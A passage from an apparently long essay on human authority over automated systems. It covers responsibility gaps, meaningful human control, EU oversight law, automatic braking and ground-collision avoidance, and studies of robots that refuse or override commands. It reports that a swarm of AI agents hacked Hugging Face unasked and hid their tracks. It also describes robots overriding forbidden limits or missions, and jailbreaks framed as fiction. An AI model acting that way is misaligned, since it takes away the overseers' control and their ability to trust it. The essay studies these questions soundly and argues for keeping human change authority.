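The Paris Court of Appeal later assigned blame very differently from the headlines, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023; it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The legal battle is likely to continue. The conviction shows that courts can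 hold companies responsible rather than the human operator, though this one came 17 years after the crash. It is compatible with Elish's view that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a much-publicised accident.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, was involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses. A software error made it display that it had delivered no dose when it had. The technicians could find this out only from patients who felt pain, and the blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer. An operator who seemed able to step in is easier to blame. Giving someone a stop button can therefore create a moral crumple zone if that person cannot tell when to press it.

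In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief still said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been streaming a television programme, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that seldom needs help and take over at a moment's notice, which people do badly. Google's designers decided that they could not reasonably solve this problem and stopped relying on such handovers. When there is no driver to take over, the company is the obvious party to blame, so less human command inside the car could make responsibility clearer.

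### When nobody qualifies for blame

A responsibility gap is the opposite failure, in which a machine does serious harm and nobody meets the conditions for blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who draw on earlier work by Andreas Matthias, Robert Sparrow and others, give the example of armed drones that select their own targets and kill civilians by mistake. The programmers may not have been able to predict which targets the drones would choose, and the soldiers who launched them may not have been able to stop the attack.

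Because such gaps are possible, premise 1, "someone must answer", makes more sense as a rule for setting up teams than as a description, which would be false because some harms are nobody's fault. The rule forbids putting a machine to work in a way that means nobody could answer for what it does, so it is a reason to assign responsibility before an accident.

Whoever decides to deploy a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict can be held responsible for that decision. This narrows the responsibility gap but may not close it. A commander who launched an unpredictable drone is to blame for taking a reckless risk, which is different from choosing to kill the people who died. If the drone had passed every reasonable test, the commander might not even have been reckless.

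### Tracking and tracing

A popular way to prevent responsibility gaps is to require "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people, not computers, keep control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it meant.

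They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything that matters. Even a person whose actions make a large difference may lack control if they cannot react properly under the circumstances or do not know what the system can do.

Their own account adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes outside them, as long as the process behind the actions responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this kind of control even while driving straight on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that include a machine, and propose two necessary conditions:

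- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

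A welding robot that kept moving after someone walked into its cell would fail the tracking condition because it did not respond to a relevant fact. An inspection system would also fail it by continuing to pass doubtful welds after the company decided that a leak could kill someone, because the system would not be responding to a moral reason. The tracing condition would not be met if the supplier had gone out of business and nobody at the factory understood the controller.

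The tracking and tracing conditions plausibly explain what went wrong on Flight 447. Tracking failed when the stall became so severe that the stall warning stopped. Tracing leads at least as much to the people who knew that the tubes could freeze as to the pilots, who were poorly placed to understand what the aircraft was doing.

Neither condition requires anyone to give orders during the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think more autonomous machines can and should remain under human control. A robot could meet both conditions while choosing its own movements, correcting its operator and outperforming everyone it works with. It would be subordinate to the purposes and limits people had set, but not necessarily to the person working beside it.

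The account of meaningful human control explains how people can remain responsible for a machine, but not whose reasons the machine should respond to when those people disagree. An employer may want speed while an assembler wants time to work safely, and both wishes can have moral weight. A machine that responded only to the people who designed and deployed it could be under meaningful human control and still treat the assembler badly.

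Tracing also becomes harder if machines come to understand their work much better than anyone who could be held responsible for it. If a system were as far beyond its overseers as the one Rost imagines, someone might formally accept responsibility for it but would not be able to understand its effects. The tracing condition would then be a reason not to use the system for that job, however well it performed.

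### Beyond the operator

If operators often take blame for things they could not control, one remedy is to hold other people responsible as well. Moon, Cunha and colleagues take this approach in *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, which grew out of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists at Dagstuhl in Germany. They say that responsibility in robotics is fundamentally human and covers a robot's whole life, from design and testing through software updates and daily operation to decommissioning.

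They also propose that engineers and philosophers work out what it takes for a robot to be explainable and predictable. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies would set up ways to report irresponsible incidents, and independent organisations would verify robots before anyone deploys them. Researchers and teachers would prepare users to live with robots.

This approach accepts all the argument's premises but draws a different conclusion from them. The designer should have authority over what the machine can do, the employer over pace and staffing, and the regulator over what is safe enough to sell. Operators need authority only over what they will have to answer for. In the British welding cell, for example, the company could have made operators answerable for following the written recovery plan and engineers answerable for whether the plan worked. The operators would then have needed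 the power to stop the robot and call for help, but not to overrule it on how to make a weld.

When people share responsibility, each can point to someone else. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the "problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example. Several programmers and executives worked on that machine, which made it harder to see what each was responsible for. A company can reduce the problem by recording who made each important decision and on what evidence. Saying that the whole team is responsible is no substitute, because it doesn't tell anyone what they were supposed to do.

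### A share for the machine

In Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein argue that AI systems should carry some of the responsibility. They start from the fact that these systems already act faster and on a larger scale than any person can oversee. They regard responsibility as a role within a larger system, and they think the purpose of assigning it is to steer behaviour rather than to find a culprit. On this view, an AI system could be responsible for monitoring a process, evaluating risks or checking decisions. In the design they propose, an AI system first learns from people how to behave well, and a second system checks its behaviour before it acts.

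They use "responsibility" to mean having a task and performing it in a way that people can inspect and correct. They say explicitly that this responsibility is neither moral nor legal, so their claim doesn't deny premise 2, although it sounds as if it does. A smoke detector is responsible for detecting smoke in much the same sense, but when it fails, the people who made, installed or neglected it have to answer for the failure.

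Their proposal still affects who should command. A checking system that could only write reports would be of little use against a fast machine, so it would need the authority to block an action. It could then overrule another machine and perhaps, if the company chose, a person. People would still have to decide when it could use that authority and answer for the results. Calling an AI "responsible" is risky because an employer might tell an injured worker that the AI was responsible and do nothing more. Nissenbaum lists blaming the computer among the obstacles to accountability, and Bryson had the same worry about institutions that use machines to avoid blame.

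A more radical proposal would make a machine legally liable. The law already holds some non-humans liable, and a court convicted both Air France and Airbus. But a company has its own money to lose and directors who can change how it behaves. A robot's owner would have to pay its fine, so a court could simply fine the owner. Legislators could require the owner to set money aside for victims in the robot's name. This might help with compensation, but it would not create anyone who could deserve blame, so the reason for keeping people in authority would remain.

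### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

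- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

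Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not require the overseer to be better than the system or to approve each decision, and it does not decide who is to blame after an accident. It addresses the main weakness of command in name only by requiring that the overseer be able to understand the system as well as override it. But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave open how much understanding is enough.

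Employers do not yet have to comply with these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, including some that allocate tasks to workers or monitor workers' performance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

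The same regulation largely stopped the AI Act from applying directly to machinery, so Article 14 will not directly cover an AI system that serves as a cobot's safety component. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system used only to make a robot faster or more convenient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

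The Machinery Regulation already has rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless carts that carry parts around a factory. CEMA, which represents European makers of agricultural machinery, explains that such a machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The supervisor need not be able to do the machine's work. The rules do not cover stationary machines, such as a robot arm bolted to the floor.

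The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), places the main duties for safe design on the manufacturer, which it defines to include a company that builds a machine for its own use. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, warns that a factory owner can also become a manufacturer by adding a machine to an existing line in a way that creates new or greater hazards. The owner must then meet the legal requirements for the whole line. The duty falls on whoever made the decision that created the hazard, not on the operator on shift.

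## When a subordinate machine may act without orders or refuse them

A company can be responsible for what a machine does without anyone ordering each of its movements. It can decide in advance that the machine may act before anyone tells it to or refuse certain instructions. Either permission conflicts with the principle Billings stated in 1997 that human operators must remain in command. The principle is hardest to defend when an operator is about to cause an accident and has only a second or two to prevent it.

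### A driver who fails to brake

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether people should have final authority depends on the situation. A person can overlook a hazard, misunderstand it or fail to foresee its consequences, and even someone who understands it may not have time to act.

They analyse two kinds of mismatch between a driver's actions and the traffic. In case alpha, the driver fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In case beta, the driver starts to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. In either case the car could warn the driver and leave the decision to them ("support by warning"), or act without leaving them the decision ("support by action").

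In case alpha, a computer first checks the traffic. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, it then checks whether the driver is braking, and it gives support only if it detects no braking. Both checks can go wrong, so the analysis needs three probabilities:

- $d$, that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe
- $r$, that the computer detects no braking when the driver is not braking
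- $w$, that the driver responds to a warning by braking

If errors in the two checks are independent, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,r\,w \qquad\qquad P_{\text{action}} = d\,r$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.95, $r$ is 0.98 and $w$ is 0.7. A warning then prevents about 65% of the accidents and automatic braking about 93%. The difference is all due to drivers who ignore the warning or don't brake in response.

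Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because $w$ cannot be greater than 1. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that the brakes work and that braking prevents the accident. The serious objection to automatic braking is false alarms. If $f$ is the probability that the computer classifies safe traffic as unsafe, a driver who has no reason to brake will get unwanted support with probability $f\,r$. This probability is the same for both kinds of support, but a needless warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

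Inagaki and Sheridan do not weigh the harm of these errors, but the invented example can be extended to do so. Suppose the computer checks the traffic 100,000 times while the driver is not braking. The traffic is unsafe on 10 of those occasions, and the computer wrongly classifies one safe occasion in 1,000 as unsafe. Automatic braking would prevent 9.3 accidents and warnings would prevent 6.5, a difference of 2.8. Either system would also respond needlessly about 98 times. Automatic braking is therefore better than warnings only if the harm of one needless braking, beyond the annoyance of a needless warning, is less than about a thirty-fifth of the harm of an accident.

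The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information before it decides. Waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to react, but automatic brakes need no human reaction time. A car allowed to brake by itself can therefore interfere less often than one allowed only to warn.

### A driver who wants to change lanes

In case beta the computer first watches the driver for signs of an intended lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks the traffic only if it finds them. Inagaki and Sheridan consider two kinds of support by action. Under soft protection the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Under hard protection the car ignores the driver's steering for a while.

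The probability of preventing an accident is again the product of the probabilities of each step. The computer has to detect the driver's intention and recognise that the traffic is unsafe. Unless the protection is hard, the driver also has to break off the lane change. Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that the computer's two steps have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, and that 70% of drivers would break off after a warning and 85% on feeling the wheel stiffen.

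| Support | Accidents prevented | Effect if the lane change was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60% | The driver hears a needless alarm |
| Soft protection | 73% | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 86% | The driver cannot change lanes |

All three interfere with a safe lane change equally often. If the computer classified 2% of safe gaps as unsafe, it would interfere with 18 safe lane changes in 1,000. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce this number. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they see risk. They may disagree about whether a gap is safe, but hardly any disagree about whether to brake for a stopped car.

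The computer can also respond to an intention that the driver never had. This is more likely than failing to detect a foot on the brake, because the computer has to predict the intention early. A needless warning would annoy the driver. Silently stiffening the wheel is a stronger intervention but would be less intrusive here, because the driver might never notice it, since the resistance can only be felt when turning the wheel. The disadvantage is that a driver who never learns that the protection came on cannot judge how often it is wrong.

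Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier compared warnings with automatic intervention in a driving simulator. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented accidents that warnings did not. The simulated computer made no errors, so the drivers were not reacting to false alarms, though they may have expected them on a real road. Inagaki and Sheridan propose soft protection as a compromise. They conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

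### The law and the driver's last word

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) points out that warnings are fully compatible with that rule, but support by action is not. Soft protection comes closer to complying because the driver can still overrule the car.

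Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which brought together government, industry and universities from 1991, adopted the principle that the driver is always in charge. Under its guidelines, an assistance system should act in line with the driver's intent and let the driver override it. When Inagaki was writing, the automatic braking systems in use in Japan were meant to make collisions less severe, not to prevent them. Regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car performed every safety action for them.

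Inagaki doubts that emergency braking would have this effect. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, works for long periods, so a driver who relies on it gains time to relax or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, too short for the driver to do anything useful with the attention saved. Drivers also see it so rarely that they have little chance to learn to trust it. But Inagaki considers only the attention saved during the emergency. Someone who believes that the car will brake if necessary can look at a phone for the whole journey, so the regulators' worry was more reasonable than he allows. He offers a framework for thinking about reliance but no measurements of how drivers behave.

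### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

Some fighter aircraft already act without orders in a version of case alpha. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014, is software that pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It works even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Defence Blog, but the pilot can override it.

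The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first save came during a steep strafing attack, when the system pulled the aircraft up at the last possible second. Another came in June 2020, after an F-22 pilot over Alaska became disoriented and lost control.

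The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% is the share it should be able to prevent, so the count of saves is better evidence of how well it has worked.

Testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the aircraft pulls up when the software commands it, but it does not show how often the software interrupts a pilot who was in no danger ($f$ in the braking example). Pilots resisted the system at first because they expected such nuisance alerts and didn't want to give up control, according to Service to America Medals, which recognises US government employees. Many changed their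 minds when the system saved its first life, weeks after installation.

Auto GCAS only has to recognise one kind of danger and respond to it in one way, which doesn't require it to be a better pilot than the person in the cockpit. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so a correct pull-up hardly ever interferes with what the pilot is trying to do. Preventing a lane change does interfere, because the driver wants to be in the other lane.

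The override lets a conscious pilot stop a mistaken pull-up, but a disoriented pilot could also use it to stop a correct one. By keeping it, the Air Force accepts some risk of losing an aircraft that a system without an override might have saved.

### Serving someone by disobeying them

A machine that brakes for an inattentive driver acts without an order. Disobeying an order that the machine has understood is more controversial. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines mathematically when disobeying would be better for the person who gave the order.

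In their model, a person and a robot want the same result. The person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't match them. The robot doesn't know her preferences and has to infer them from her orders. Two quantities describe how it behaves. Its obedience $\mathcal{O}$ is the probability that it does what she orders. Its autonomy advantage $\Delta$ is how much better, on average, its action suits her preferences than the ordered action would have done:

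$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the robot's action} - \text{value of the ordered action}]$$

A robot that always obeys a person does what she orders, so its $\Delta$ is exactly zero and it can do no better than her orders.

An invented example shows how a robot could do better. A worker wants a cobot to handle every part slowly, but one order in five is wrong because she is tired or presses the wrong button. The cobot starts with no idea whether she prefers slow or fast. It then receives four orders for "slow" and one for "fast". Each "slow" makes it four times as likely that she prefers slow handling, and the "fast" makes it four times less likely, so the odds are now

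$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{4-1} = 64 \text{ to } 1$$

An obedient cobot would handle the fifth part fast. One that acts on its inference would handle it slowly, and there is about a 98% chance that this is what she wants. Over many parts, the obedient cobot does what she wants 80% of the time, while the other almost always does.

Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. A robot that makes the best possible inference never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better by sometimes disobeying unless the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

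These proofs assume that the robot can represent everything she cares about. If it can't, it can disobey too often and do worse than if it simply followed orders. Suppose that a quarter of the parts are plastic, that she wants those handled fast, and that the cobot has no information about material. She still gives the right order 80% of the time. About 65% of her orders will be for "slow", so the cobot concludes that she likes slow handling and treats every part that way. This is right for 75% of the parts, while obeying every order would be right for 80%. The cobot also follows only 65% of her orders, while one that knew about plastic would follow 80%.

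Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions and human preferences over ten features. Robots whose models of those preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than always obeying. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

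The way a robot infers a person's preferences also matters. Maximum likelihood, a simple method, chooses the preferences that would make the person's past orders most probable. When people's mistakes follow the pattern the model assumes, a robot using this method is at least as likely to obey a first order as any other robot that infers preferences. Its actions also stay the same if its designers have misjudged how often people make mistakes. The theoretically best robot's actions can change in that case, so maximum likelihood may be safer in practice.

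Milli and colleagues use this property to check for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each one, it works out what it would have done if it had inferred the person's preferences from that order alone. If the model is complete, that action should nearly always match the order. Frequent mismatches mean people are giving orders that no preferences in the model can explain, so the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

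The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Under the long-term advice, a robot that has completely learned a person's preferences follows her order only if it would have chosen the same action anyway. Her earlier orders taught it what she wants, but further orders make no difference. Oddly, she then gets what she prefers but has no authority in the ordinary sense, unless she also prefers to be able to decide and the designers remembered to include that preference.

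### A robot that refused to stop

Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* tested in 2009 whether people would accept a robot that sometimes refused commands. Ten students at Indiana University each led an imaginary mission on another planet. The student had to find boxes in a room and "measure rocks" by solving the multiplication problems inside the boxes. At the same time, the student gave spoken commands to a simulated robot, shown on a screen. The robot had to find a place with good reception and transmit the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes, and the mission failed if the robot had not transmitted the data by then.

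Every student did three runs with a robot that only followed commands and three with a robot that could also act on its own. The second robot had three goals, namely to obey commands, to find a good location and to transmit in time. It gave precedence to the goal with the highest priority, which was the goal's importance multiplied by its urgency. Importance was a benefit minus a cost. Obeying commands had a constant priority:

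$$(1800 - 600) \times 0.5 = 600$$

The urgency of transmitting rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over 240 seconds, so after $t$ seconds its priority was

$$(1800 - 200) \times 0.46 \times \frac{t}{240}$$

This passes 600 after about 196 seconds, and from then on the robot would transmit regardless of the student's orders. From 150 seconds, it would look for a transmission location if it didn't have one. If the student told it to stop, it apologised and explained that it was trying to find a location.

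The students transmitted their data in an average of 2.6 runs out of three with this robot and 0.8 with the obedient one. They gave it 54 commands, compared with 80 for the obedient one. They completed the same number of multiplications with each robot and got slightly more right with this one, though with ten students that difference could easily be chance. Nine of the ten gave at least one command that the robot refused. Even so, they rated the two robots almost equally disobedient, at 4.6 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale, and thought the refusing robot acted much more like a member of the team.

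The experiment does not show that refusing commands helped, because the more successful robot also took the initiative. A robot that looked for a location unprompted, but stopped when told to, might have transmitted just as often. The experimenters also designed the robot's judgement to be sound, since they knew the deadline and had made transmission the condition for success. They planned a further study of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions would harm the mission. People may be much less forgiving if a robot that refuses to stop turns out to be wrong, or if it is in the same room as them.

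### What a guide dog may refuse

People have long relied on subordinates that disobey for their benefit. Trainers teach guide dogs "intelligent disobedience", such as refusing a handler's command to walk into traffic. *See Spot Guide* (2024) describes dogs using this skill when they understand something about the surroundings that the handler does not, such as the presence of a speeding car or a sudden drop. The project developed a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot as a guide for blind people. The paper lists intelligent disobedience as something guide dogs do, but only as "possible" for the robot.

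Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers should give AI teammates the ability to disobey, because a machine that only obeys cannot contribute what it does better than people. She uses a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. For example, a blind woman on her way to a bakery might tell a robot guide to go forward. The robot has a standing objective, to keep her safe, and a local one, to do what she currently wants. It infers that she plans to cross the road here. It then checks the plan against both objectives and detects an approaching car. In the last step, mediation, it can ask her what she wants, propose another crossing or refuse to move.

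The robot considers her plan as well as her latest order. The next turn might be safe but lead to a crossing she cannot manage. The robot can keep her safe and still get her to the bakery by suggesting another route before the turn.

Mirsky also describes what disobedience could look like at six levels of autonomy. The last column below shows what each of her examples overrides.

| Level | Mirsky's example | What the machine overrides |
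|---|---|---|
| 0, none | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty | Nothing; it only looks like disobedience |
| 1, support | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user dismisses the correction | The user's decision |
| 2, occasional | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to go on when a small animal is in the way | The user's order |
| 3, limited | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing because of unexpected bleeding | The user's control |
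| 4, full within limits | A warehouse robot crosses a forbidden safety zone in an emergency | A limit that people set in advance |
| 5, full | A farm-management system switches the farm to a crop outside its mission | The mission itself |

Not all of these are good models for a subordinate. The grammar checker example contradicts Mirsky's description of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction. Taking that decision away from the user is also a bad idea, because odd wording in a contract may be deliberate. At levels 2 and 3 the machine disobeys its user to do the job its designers built it for, like a guide dog that won't cross the road. At levels 4 and 5 it disregards the limits or purpose that people gave it, like a guide dog that abandons its job to become a sheepdog.

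Mirsky proposes that, for now, researchers study disobedience only where the machine and its human teammates have the same objectives. They should clearly define where it may act by itself, and human designers should keep "ultimate control" over its actions. The farm-management system is hard to reconcile with that last condition, unless people can stop it before it ploughs up the old crop. Mirsky also warns that others can exploit a machine's capacity to disobey. People already get language models to ignore safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and they might get a system that can override instructions to override its own safeguards.

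A guide dog's refusal to lead is also limited, because the handler can still let go of the harness and step into the road. Hard protection in a car goes further, because it prevents the driver from acting. Refusing to take part in something generally needs less justification than stopping someone else from doing it.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the relationship as a mathematical game between a human leader and a better-informed follower. The follower's best strategy gets them to the goal if a safe route exists and prevents harm if none does. The game assumes that dangers stay where they are, but real traffic moves, so a refusal that was right at first can quickly become an obstruction.

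### Failing the task rather than breaking the rule

Microsoft has taken a much stricter line for its own AI models. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes the code as making the models "subordinate, aligned, and contained". If a model cannot complete a task without breaking the code, it must fail the task. Microsoft accepts that its systems may be narrower as a result.

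Microsoft's draft code ranks above the policies of the company that deploys a model, which rank above the user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the draft's Human Control Requirements, which neither companies nor users can switch off. A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not set its own goals, gain more access than its task needs, hide its actions from auditors or keep working after its authorisation expires.

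The code requires models to refuse some orders, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, and allows them to decline others. But it does not allow a model to decide by itself to do something that nobody authorised.

Some of the other machines in this section would comply with such rules and others would not, although Microsoft wrote the rules for its own models and not for cars or aircraft. Auto GCAS would comply, because the Air Force authorised it to pull up and the pilot can interrupt it. A robot guide that refused to lead someone into traffic would also comply, if keeping that person safe was part of its task. The Indiana robot would not, because it kept moving after its team leader told it to stop. Mirsky's warehouse robot would not either, because it enters a zone that people have forbidden.

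The Indiana robot weighed obedience against its other goals, so an urgent enough goal could outweigh it. Microsoft's draft makes human control a fixed limit that no goal can outweigh. One argument for a fixed limit is that a system pursuing a task is badly placed to judge whether the task justifies breaking a rule. In July 2026, a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft responds by counting any violation of the code as a failure, even if the model gets the result someone wanted.

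The analysis by Milli and colleagues also supports caution for now. A machine with an incomplete picture of what people want will disobey too often, and nobody can give it a complete one. But they would see a loss in a permanent rule of this kind if machines came to understand people's wishes better than people's orders express them.

Designers could write most exceptions that a critic can describe, such as an emergency, into the rules in advance. Suppose a fire starts in a warehouse, and a robot could carry explosives to safety only by leaving its permitted work area. Under a rule like Microsoft's, it would have to leave them where they were. But the owner could authorise the robot in advance to leave through a particular gate whenever the fire alarm sounds, and it could then carry the explosives out without disobeying anyone.

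In an emergency that nobody foresaw, a machine might do good by breaking a rule. A fixed limit prevents that good, but it also prevents the harm the machine would do by breaking rules mistakenly. Whether the good or the harm is greater depends on how well the machine judges situations that nobody has tested, so its record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence either way.

Leaving a task unfinished can also do harm. A surgical robot that stopped halfway through a suture might leave the patient worse off than if it had never begun. Designers therefore have to decide what a machine should do when it stops. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario that checks whether a model told to stop transferring files does so without undoing the transfers it has already finished. Undoing those transfers would itself be an unauthorised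 action.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, so the draft is evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models behave. The company asked for public comments and plans to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide models it develops from 2027.

### Does a permitted override end subordination?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sing. When he later demands that they untie him, they tie him tighter. They remain his subordinates because he gave them permission to refuse that order. A driver who chooses a car with automatic braking is in much the same position, because she decided in advance to let the car override her driving.

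Often, though, someone else made the earlier decision. If a manufacturer or regulator imposes hard protection on a driver who never wanted it, the car is subordinate to them and, for a few seconds, not to her. Mirsky makes a similar point in reply to critics who say that a programmed refusal is not real disobedience. She says the machine disobeys its user but not its developers. The Indiana robot overruled its team leader only because the experimenters had capped the urgency of transmitting at 0.46. If they had capped it at 0.35, transmitting would never have outranked obedience.

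A machine permitted to override people can still be their subordinate if they keep the change authority, meaning the permission to alter who controls what. They do not have to be able to use it at every moment. Odysseus could not take his permission back during the Sirens' song, and a driver may be unable to intervene in two seconds of emergency braking. But someone must be able to withdraw the permission afterwards, and the machine must not resist. A machine that could renew its own permission, or prevent people from cancelling it, would no longer be subordinate in any useful sense, even if people had first granted it freely.

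The scope of the permission matters as well. Permission to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground leaves the pilot in charge of nearly everything, and an investigator can usually establish later whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Permission to overrule the operator whenever the machine knows better could be just as revocable, but the operator would have nothing to decide until somebody revoked it. The machine would still be subordinate to the owner who gave it that permission, but not to the operator.

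## What happens to results when the less capable party decides

If an owner does not let a machine overrule its operator, the work may be slower or worse as a result. Researchers have measured this loss in two main ways. Some change who directs a team and see how its results change. Others compare a person who uses a machine's advice with the same machine working alone. The first kind of test is better evidence about authority, because a machine working alone has no one to direct.

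### A robot that assigns the jobs

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, tested who should assign the work in a small team. Each participant led a team with a robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter. The team had to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit had to be fetched, which included checking that it was complete, and then assembled. The participant and the assistant could do both jobs. The robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, longer than most people needed.

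The rules imitated those of a factory. Only one team member could use an inspection station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Each participant worked under three conditions:

- **Manual.** The participant decided who would do each of the 16 jobs.
- **Semi-autonomous.** The participant chose their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
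- **Autonomous.** The robot assigned every job, including the participant's.

The robot used a scheduling program, and the participants had the same information about how long each team member took over each job. Let $C_{a,j}$ be the time that member $a$ needs for job $j$, and let $A_{a,j}$ be 1 if that member does the job and 0 otherwise. The aim was to make the busiest member's workload as small as possible:

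$$\min_A \; \max_a \; \sum_j C_{a,j} A_{a,j}$$

The robot also put the jobs in order under all three conditions, so the participants never controlled the whole plan.

The 24 participants came from around a university campus. Their teams' average times, in seconds, were:

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The robot and the participant | 108 | 564 | 672 |
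| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The teams took almost six minutes longer when the participant assigned all the jobs, but planning accounted for nearly five of those minutes. Each participant wrote out a full plan only once and might have become much faster with practice. The difference in assembly time, about a minute or 12%, is stronger evidence that the robot's plans were better.

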